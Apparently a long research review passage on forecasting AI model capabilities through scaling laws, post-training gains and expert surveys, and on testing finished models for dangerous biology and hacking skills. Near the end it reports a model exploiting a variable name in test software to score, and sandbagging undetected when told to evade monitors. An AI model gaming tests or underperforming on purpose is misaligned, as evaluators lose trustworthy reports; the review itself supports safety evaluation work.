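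The method leaves out the hardest problems, which seriously limits its use for safety work. It covers only problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because otherwise nobody can estimate the logarithm of a model's pass rate. This excludes problems that only the large model can solve, and a test for dangerous new abilities may consist mostly of such problems. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

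Meta's forecast for the largest Llama 3 model extrapolated about as far. The model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest run in the ladder. The two-step method only slightly underestimated its score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science. This is a good result, but it covers only one benchmark, and including Llama 2 models shortened the extrapolation in the second step. Meta also used the ladder to choose the model's size. The fit gave 402 billion weights, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion.

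### Whether abilities emerge suddenly

Forecasts like these would be impossible if abilities appeared without warning. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, recount the dispute over whether they do. Several groups, including Wei and colleagues in 2022, had described "emergent abilities" that changed unpredictably with scale. Researchers including Schaeffer and co-authors in 2023 later replied that such changes could come from the choice of scoring rule, or from tests with too few samples to detect a low success rate.

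Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, will solve 0.1 per cent of such problems. At 80 per cent per step it will solve 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it will solve 60 per cent. The score seems to jump even though the model improves steadily at the steps, and a scorer who counted correct steps would have been able to predict the improvement.

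The scoring rule does not explain every jump in test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent". Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that test scores become predictable only after pretraining loss falls below a certain level. A jump can also matter even if a different scoring rule would have smoothed it out. A model that gets nine of the ten steps of a cyberattack right has still failed. Thresholds often depend on the strict score, which counts only complete success, so a forecaster should forecast that score as well as track partial success as an early warning.

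Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which is that a model can give the right answer a higher probability and still score worse. To score a question, a tester takes the probability the model gives each available answer, rescales these probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, and marks the question correct if the right answer has the highest. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and the nearest wrong one 1 per cent, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. The small model gets the question right. A larger model that gives the same two answers 4 and 5 per cent gets it wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model did.

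Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities, this was true of only about 40 per cent. Scoring by accuracy weakened the correlation further, and the Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence in the right answer, did not restore it. To forecast a multiple-choice score well, a developer would also have to predict the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer.

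### Going directly from compute to score

The two-step method can also accumulate errors, because any mistake in the loss carries over into the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted scores directly to compute. Their 130 experiments included models with up to 17 billion weights and up to 350 billion training tokens, which they tested on twelve benchmarks. Their formula is:

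−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy corrected for guessing. For example, a model that scores 40 per cent on a test with four options, where guessing gives 25 per cent, has a Q of (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20 per cent.

They fitted the curves to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast the scores of larger ones. The direct method had an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. The direct forecasts were off by about half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, but by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

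In the worked example, the direct formula gives almost the same answer as the two-step method. If the developer fits it to the models that scored 13 and 50 per cent, it predicts 78 per cent for the planned model. If the developer also includes the model that scored 1 per cent, a least-squares fit on logarithmic scales predicts 75 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues excluded models that scored less than five points above the guessing rate, because such scores varied too much.

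Their result is evidence against the two-step method, but only for short extrapolations, since the largest models had at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit. Their explanation, that errors compound, is also open to doubt. On average, the two-step curves in their results fitted the small models worse as well as extrapolating worse, although they write that these curves often fitted the small models better. The two-step curves may therefore have had the wrong shape.

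No forecasting method has been the most accurate on every test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested forecasts of one model's accuracy, that of OLMo-3-7B, later in its pretraining. On ARC Challenge, two fits based on loss had errors of 13 and 7 points, while a fit based on a different proxy metric had an error of 2. On the easier questions in ARC Easy, one of the loss-based fits was off by 0.1 points and the fit based on the other metric by 4.9. A developer can make both a direct and a two-step forecast from the same ladder with little extra compute. If the two forecasts disagree by more than the stated interval, the interval is too narrow.

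### When the small models score zero

Neither method works if all the small models score zero, as they may on the hardest tests. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the test easier by controlled amounts. The tester gives the model part of a worked solution, either just the beginning or a version with a random share of the words hidden. At a hint level of 0 the model gets only the original question, and at 0.5 it also gets half of the solution.

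Small models that always fail on their own sometimes succeed when given part of the solution. The main trial used Delphi, a public series of models pretrained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, their scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7 per cent.

More help and more compute raise accuracy in a similar way, so one curve can cover both. Apart from adjustments for a floor and a ceiling, it is:

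Accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log C + b × H + c)))

H is the hint level. The forecaster fits a, b and c to the small models' scores at all hint levels, then forecasts the score on the original test by entering the planned compute and setting H to 0.

Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score (25.9 per cent) to within 3 points, using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP. A standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. The successful forecast used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model with access to the solution influences the small model's choice of each token. Both models must split text into tokens in the same way for this to work.

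Across Delphi and four families of post-trained models, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, a standard fit to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100 per cent for a larger model that scored 12 per cent, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. The main comparison left out cases where every model scored above zero, so the standard method's error on ordinary tests is smaller than 21 points.

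For the hacking exercises, a hint could be the first few steps of a successful attack. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest something similar for tests of AI agents but have not tried it. The method also needs a verified solution to each problem. For now, hints are a good way to forecast scores on mathematics and general knowledge exams, but they are untested on safety evaluations of dangerous skills.

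### Revising the forecast during training

After training begins, the developer can revise its forecast using early results. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on records of 144 training runs. It predicts the remaining test scores in a run from those in the first 20 per cent and from the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens of held-out text.

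On 66 tasks, the method's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped fits, even though Hu and colleagues gave the standard fits the true future losses. Its 80 per cent intervals contained the actual score 77.6 per cent of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Few forecasting methods come with such a check. The study covered only classification tasks, where the model picks from fixed answers, and the method is no help before training.

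Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked whether general-purpose language models could make similar forecasts. They collected 682 training runs and gave forecasters the first 20 per cent of each run, with its settings and code. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. Giving the language models the records of related runs reduced their errors on loss curves by 39 per cent. But none of the methods could reliably predict which runs would fail.

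### How forecasts go wrong and what a reviewer can detect

Forecasts of test scores often fail. In a 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, varied too much, followed no trend or fell as models improved.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The models tested fell on a single curve of performance against loss, whatever their size or data strategy. But the paper averaged accuracy over five tests, and on harder tests it used the models' loss on the correct answers instead of their scores. Averaging smooths out the irregularities of single tests, so a forecast of a broad average deserves more trust than a forecast of one dangerous skill.

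**Scores at the floor.** If nearly all the ladder's scores are close to the guessing rate, a developer can fit almost any curve to them. A reviewer can easily detect this by counting the models in the forecast file that scored clearly above the guessing rate. The worked example has only two, which is too few to test the shape of a curve. The reviewer should also check whether the developer dropped the hardest questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, because the forecast then does not cover them.

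A scaling law holds for a particular mixture of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, though trends on general questions remained smooth. The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Which dataset seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or code.

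*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, quantifies this problem. When the developers ranked models by loss on held-out training documents, the ranking agreement with benchmark scores was only 42 per cent. It rose to 93 per cent with a selected set of texts, but this figure is inflated because the developers chose some of those texts for their agreement with the benchmarks.

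A reviewer can tell from a complete file whether the smaller runs and the planned run use the same data, and which text the developer used to measure loss. If the developer changes the data after filing the forecast, the reviewer can find out only by comparing the file with records of the actual run. The file also can't show whether test questions later leaked into the training data.

A short test adds chance variation to every point on the curve. Two training runs with the same settings can also turn out differently because each starts from random weights. When Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several runs for most of the budgets in the Delphi ladder, their forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 10.2 points when they used only one run for each budget.

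Poorly tuned models are another source of noise. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with between 4 and 34 million weights and varied how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They could not see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations, saw an imprecise one with 64, and got an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings. A reviewer can detect all these problems if the file lists the number of questions, attempts, repeated runs and settings, but not if it contains only the best run at each size.

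**Extrapolation too far beyond the ladder.** This is the easiest problem for reviewers to measure, by dividing the planned compute by that of the largest model in the ladder. The distance over which forecasts stay reliable depends on the test. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) ran a backtest on Pythia-12B, a model trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Forecasts of its pass rates on one benchmark were useful when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute, and unreliable otherwise. GPT-4 and Llama 3 show that longer extrapolations can work, but their developers chose which results to publish. A developer that wants to extrapolate more than a hundredfold should have to show a backtest over the same distance on the same test.

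Even a complete forecast file cannot show whether the trend will break beyond the ladder of smaller runs. A forecast for the Hindsight Neglect task would have passed every check on the file because earlier models followed a clear downward trend, but GPT-4 reversed it. For a dangerous skill, the developer should repeat the test at checkpoints during training, even if the forecast file passes every check.

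## Forecasting the gains that come after pretraining

A forecast based on pretraining describes a model that hardly anyone will use, because developers raise its scores before release with reinforcement learning, tools, agent software and more computation for each answer. Users and outside programmers find further improvements afterwards. Kaplan's pairs of models with equal loss but very different index scores show how much these stages can add.

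Post-training methods also take a growing share of developers' effort. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 13 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index, so a forecast based on compute alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

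### Fitting a curve to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues found that scores during reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve:

Score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it starts, and A is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It will score 45 per cent after 4,000 GPU-hours, 50 per cent after 8,000 and 54 per cent after 16,000.

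In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the score up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

These are good results, but the forecasts reached only two or three times as far as the data and apply to a single training recipe. A developer that changes its recipe needs a new curve. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Some recipes that led early in training fell behind later. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a new skill.

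In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Forecasts for mathematics tests held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. The same mathematics training also changed the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. A developer therefore cannot forecast a hacking score from a curve fitted to mathematics scores.

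Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly. Later, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simple curve, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. In the invented example, a simple curve through the scores at 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours gives 55 per cent at 16,000, a point above the S-shaped curve. At 64,000, the simple curve gives 65 per cent, which is above the ceiling, while the S-shaped curve gives 58.

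A developer can find the ceiling only by training long enough for scores to level off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they trained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They had enough data to fit the S-shaped curve at only one model size, so they used the simple curve for the other sizes.

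Shen and colleagues' main finding was that, at equal reinforcement learning compute, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher on the puzzles, with a rank correlation that rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as that compute grew. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. They found the same pattern in a language model with a billion weights trained on mathematics. This is compatible with Kaplan's pairs, because Shen and colleagues kept the recipe fixed, while the models in each pair had different post-training. Loss can therefore help forecast the score after reinforcement learning, provided the developer also forecasts the amount of reinforcement learning and does not change the method.

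### More computation at run time

A user can raise a model's score without any training by letting it try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

Chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves every problem in a test 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 10 independent attempts, and an 87 per cent chance in 100. But a model can average 2 per cent by succeeding 4 per cent of the time on half the problems and never on the others. With 100 attempts at each problem, it would be expected to solve only 49 per cent of them. To forecast a score for many attempts, the developer needs the success rate on each problem as well as the average.

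Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score with one attempt while lowering its score with many. This was the most common pattern in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared trained models with the originals at one attempt and at 1,024. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, both scores rose, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. The score for many attempts matters most where success is easy to check, as when an attacker can see whether an exploit has worked and keep trying. It matters less for medical advice, where the user has to pick one answer.

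Models can also reason for longer before they answer. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a curve to published results on a mathematics competition and accurately extrapolated the error rate to longer reasoning. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one test, and there is much less evidence of this kind than for pretraining. For now, a developer should measure its current model at several reasoning lengths, extend that curve cautiously, and state the reasoning length and number of attempts its forecast covers.

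### Converting improvements into equivalent compute

Tools, prompts and agent software come in too many forms for each to have its own scaling curve. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, a tester measures the score of a model with the improvement, then estimates how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The gain is that estimate divided by the compute used to train the improved model. For example, if a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and given a web browser does as well as a plain model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the browser's gain is 5.

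| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agent software, on programming problems | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

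Extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as pretraining, so once a leading model is released, people who could never afford to pretrain one can afford to improve it.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published results instead of running experiments, and had limited confidence in each one. Most are minimums, and all apply only to tests that suit the technique. For instance, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. Nobody knew how large the total gain would be if a developer combined several techniques.

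In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same method to models trained to reason at length. Its central estimate was a gain of about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer reasoning. That comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

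A range from 1 to 100 is very wide for a forecast. In the previous section's scaling-law example, the model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scored 13 per cent. A gain of 10 would raise that score to 50 per cent, and a gain of 100 would raise it to 79 per cent. This uncertainty is much larger than the error in a typical loss forecast.

Estimates of the combined effect of all improvements differ just as widely. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold saving in training compute each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute and estimated a saving of about sixtyfold. Over two years, the two estimates differ by a factor of 100. Compute-equivalent gains are useful for comparing techniques but too uncertain to be the only basis for a forecast.

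### The upper edge of what models reach

A forecaster can look at what other developers have achieved with a given amount of pretraining, instead of adding up separate gains. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the models were open-weight, and many were versions of the same pretrained model that different people had post-trained. The data therefore include improvements that outsiders made after release.

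An average over such a collection would be a poor measure of risk, because it includes many careless attempts. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of compute, penalising each point a model scored above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point below it. This places the curve near the top of the data without letting a few outliers determine it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated score was 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard competition mathematics and 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

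The method also indicates that a pretraining forecast is most likely to fall short on mathematics and instruction following, where pretrained models were far below the edge. They were already close to it on MMLU-Pro.

To check whether the edge moved over time, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the edge was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. But only 2 per cent of models should exceed the edge, so an error of 2 points can mean that twice as many do. The later periods were also only three months long, and the tests covered only amounts of compute for which the earlier period had data.

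A longer check, with 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026, gave a similar result. The old edge held on most tests but kept rising on mathematics, mainly among models with the most compute. In a related analysis by model size, between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the edge for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on mathematics and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

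Hacking exercises probably resemble the mathematics test more than the knowledge test, because a program can check the answers and developers can use similar tasks in reinforcement learning. For such skills, a developer should treat the edge as the minimum a good team could reach, and estimate it again whenever strong new models appear. A developer planning a run larger than any in the data would also be extrapolating the curve, and Zhang and colleagues did not test that kind of extrapolation.

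### Trends across released models

The simplest method uses only release dates and scores. A forecaster plots the best score at each date, fits a line and extends it to the date of the planned model. Released models have already been through post-training, so the trend includes all the gains described above. An outsider can calculate it without knowing anyone's training plans. The method fails if the pace of improvement changes.

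Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Extending the old index trend from April 2024 would have forecast only about 53 per cent of the gain that followed.

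The same problem arose with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, roughly 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. Anthropic fitted the trend with the change in growth rate placed at different dates. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change came with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it came with Opus 4.6. The second estimate depended almost entirely on one model, and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

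Seven months later, the scores Kaplan published allow a rough check. Starting from 161, the old trend would have given a forecast of about 170 for November 2026, the moderate acceleration 178, and the extreme one 200. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. The close match is partly luck, because the starting score was read from a chart and Anthropic may have changed the tests in its index since April. Still, both the forecaster who dismissed the jump as an outlier and the one who extended it in full would have been well off. After a jump like this, a forecaster should publish forecasts from several plausible slopes, then use the scores of the next few models to narrow them down.

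### How well human forecasters have done

People can account for things a fitted line leaves out, such as a new training method or a laboratory's plans. The best record of scored forecasts comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted the top AI results at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Score after o3's results | Median forecast | Outcome |
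|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecasts were off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. Most of the forecasters had learned of the survey from its organisers' newsletter or posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this later were about as accurate on the benchmarks.

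The survey's timing did much to shape the FrontierMath forecast. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced o3's score of 24 per cent while the survey was still open. That score already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025, and later participants gave considerably higher forecasts.

The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons some participants gave, Epoch AI suggests that participants had not extrapolated the existing trend, and that many expected laboratories to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

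The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. The largest miss was on CBRN risks, where many participants had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

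Forecasts for 2026 have so far been too low. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made predictions on 14 January and soon afterwards called those for software engineering "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked what the longest METR time horizon would be at the end of the year, measured at 80 per cent success instead of 50. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The year-end horizon may be hard to establish because METR began to run out of sufficiently difficult tasks in June.

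Some forecasts have been too high. The SWE-Bench median was 7 points above the outcome, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was speeding up software research less than the project had predicted. But in the 2025 survey, every error in the hacking and biology forecasts was an underestimate. A developer that asks experts to forecast a dangerous skill should show them the past scores and the recent trend before they answer. Until there is a better record, it should also plan for a result at least 20 points above their median one-year forecast.

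## Measuring what the finished model can do

Forecasts of dangerous skills have often been too low, so developers have to test the finished model regardless of what they predicted. In a dangerous-capability assessment, testers try to find out whether the model could help someone cause severe harm or cause it without human direction. The leading companies' safety frameworks focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

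### The procedure

1. The testers state the harm, who would cause it, and what skills and money that person would have.
2. With specialists, they list the steps the person would have to complete and identify the ones that stop most people today.
3. They choose tests for those limiting steps and write down which scores would be cause for concern.
4. They pick the version of the model to test.
5. They work to draw out its full ability, within a stated budget of time and computation. This is elicitation.
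6. They score the results, read the transcripts, fix any faults in the test and run it again.
7. They compare the results with the capability threshold and record the decision and the reasons for it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets two biological thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or completes the whole process by itself. OpenAI thinks a novice mostly lacks hands-on laboratory skill, so its tests for High cover troubleshooting failed experiments. Its tests for Critical cover biological design.

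If OpenAI has misjudged what prevents people from carrying out an attack, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes a method that relies less on this judgement by simulating a long stretch of the attack and measuring how far people get with and without the model. This costs much more, so the Forum suggests starting with a cheap comparison against a model already judged safe. A model that consistently scores lower usually needs no further assessment, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to compare with.

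### Which version to test

A developer usually has several versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair also describes tests on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests.

Safeguards can make a capable model look weak. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93 to 56 per cent when its safeguards interfered with independent testing. The lower figure fairly describes what the public can use, but not what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting around its safeguards.

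OpenAI accounts for refusals by publishing two scores, one of which counts every refusal as a success. The table gives both scores for Astra on the four tests for the High threshold. On three of the tests, OpenAI set the level of concern at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. On the tacit knowledge test, it based the level on the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Level of concern | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
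|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The conclusion from the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasions and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. OpenAI's method counts refusals as correct, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The adjusted figure is therefore a cautious upper limit rather than a measurement. Measuring what the model knows would require testing a version that answers the questions.

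Even tests of a helpful-only version may understate what the final model can do. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, while its helpful-only version scored 0.35. The helpful-only version scored higher on a test of predicting which viruses enter which cells, with 0.45 to Astra's 0.42. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores for the protein test, which is the right practice for every test of this kind.

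### Elicitation

Weak elicitation can hide almost all of a skill. Google's Project Naptime used basic techniques to raise the score on one class of exercises in CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta, from 5 to 100 per cent. A tester who had stopped at 5 per cent would have reported that the skill was nearly absent.

A model's score depends heavily on its tools and agent software. A hacking model needs to run code, inspect programs and keep notes over a long task, as a human attacker would. For its longest hacking tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access, debuggers and up to 64 copies of the model working on parts of the problem. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI kept the test offline and blocked the installation of new software, partly to make it harder for the model to cheat or break out. These limits are sensible,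 but they mean the model was tested with fewer tools than an attacker would give it.

Repeated attempts can raise a score considerably. The security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The average is the relevant figure for a user who gets one try, but a patient attacker can keep trying until an attempt works, so testers should publish both the average and the number of scenarios solved at least once.

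Testers can also show a model earlier work. In one Anthropic test, models analyse unfamiliar RNA sequences and design new ones. The standard version allows two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In a second version, Anthropic raised the limits to 24 hours and two million tokens, and gave each model eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This comparison can't separate the effect of the reports from that of the extra time and tokens, but the standard test clearly did not reach the model's limit.

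Further training can reveal abilities that prompting misses. A developer can fine-tune a copy of the model to stop refusing, or train it on practice tasks that resemble the test. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can cheaply do the same, so a developer should test with further training if it plans to publish the weights or doubts that it can protect them. OpenAI tested Astra with different prompts and agent software. It warned that more fine-tuning, longer runs or other software might reveal more, and called its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

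Elicitation can continue indefinitely, so testers need a fixed budget. They should set it before they see the scores and give every model the same one. Otherwise, they may work hardest on the model they expect to do well, or stop early on the one they hope to release. The budget can determine the result. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a web browser for the first time, so testers with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure.

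MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, estimating that the people Anthropic compared with its model had two to ten times the model's resources. The best solution is to publish scores at several budgets, as OpenAI does for ExploitGym by plotting success against the number of tokens used. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, readers know it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

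### What the transcripts show

To find out why a model failed, testers read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what it wrote and did. Signs of under-elicitation include refusing the task, giving a deliberately vague answer, giving up with most of the budget unused, losing hours to a broken tool, and finding the answer but submitting it in the wrong format. Testers should fix these problems and rerun the task, or at least report how many such failures there were. A failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability when it tried several sensible approaches and got stuck on the hard part of the problem.

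Faults in the test can also keep scores down. OpenAI dropped one test of research ability partly because some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. It also found a fault in the public scoring program for SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find software flaws. The program could not accurately trace the causes of the flaws, and this capped the score any model could reach.

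Other faults push scores up. In a protein test with one correct answer in each set of five, OpenAI found that early versions of Astra had worked out that only one was correct from a variable name in the test software. In a hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but received full credit for using a different one it had learned in training. OpenAI would have missed both problems if it had looked only at the scores.

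Reading transcripts has limits too. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, or underperform on purpose, without detection.

### From question sets to uplift trials

The types of test form a ladder, with the cheapest at the bottom and the closest to real harm at the top.

| Type of test | Main cost | What a high result means | What a low result means |
|---|---|---|---|
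| Question set | Writing the questions and testing experts on them | The model has knowledge that specialists use | The skill is probably absent, if the model tried to answer |
| Automated agent task | Building a realistic environment; computing time | The model can complete that step unaided | The skill, the tools or the budget was lacking |
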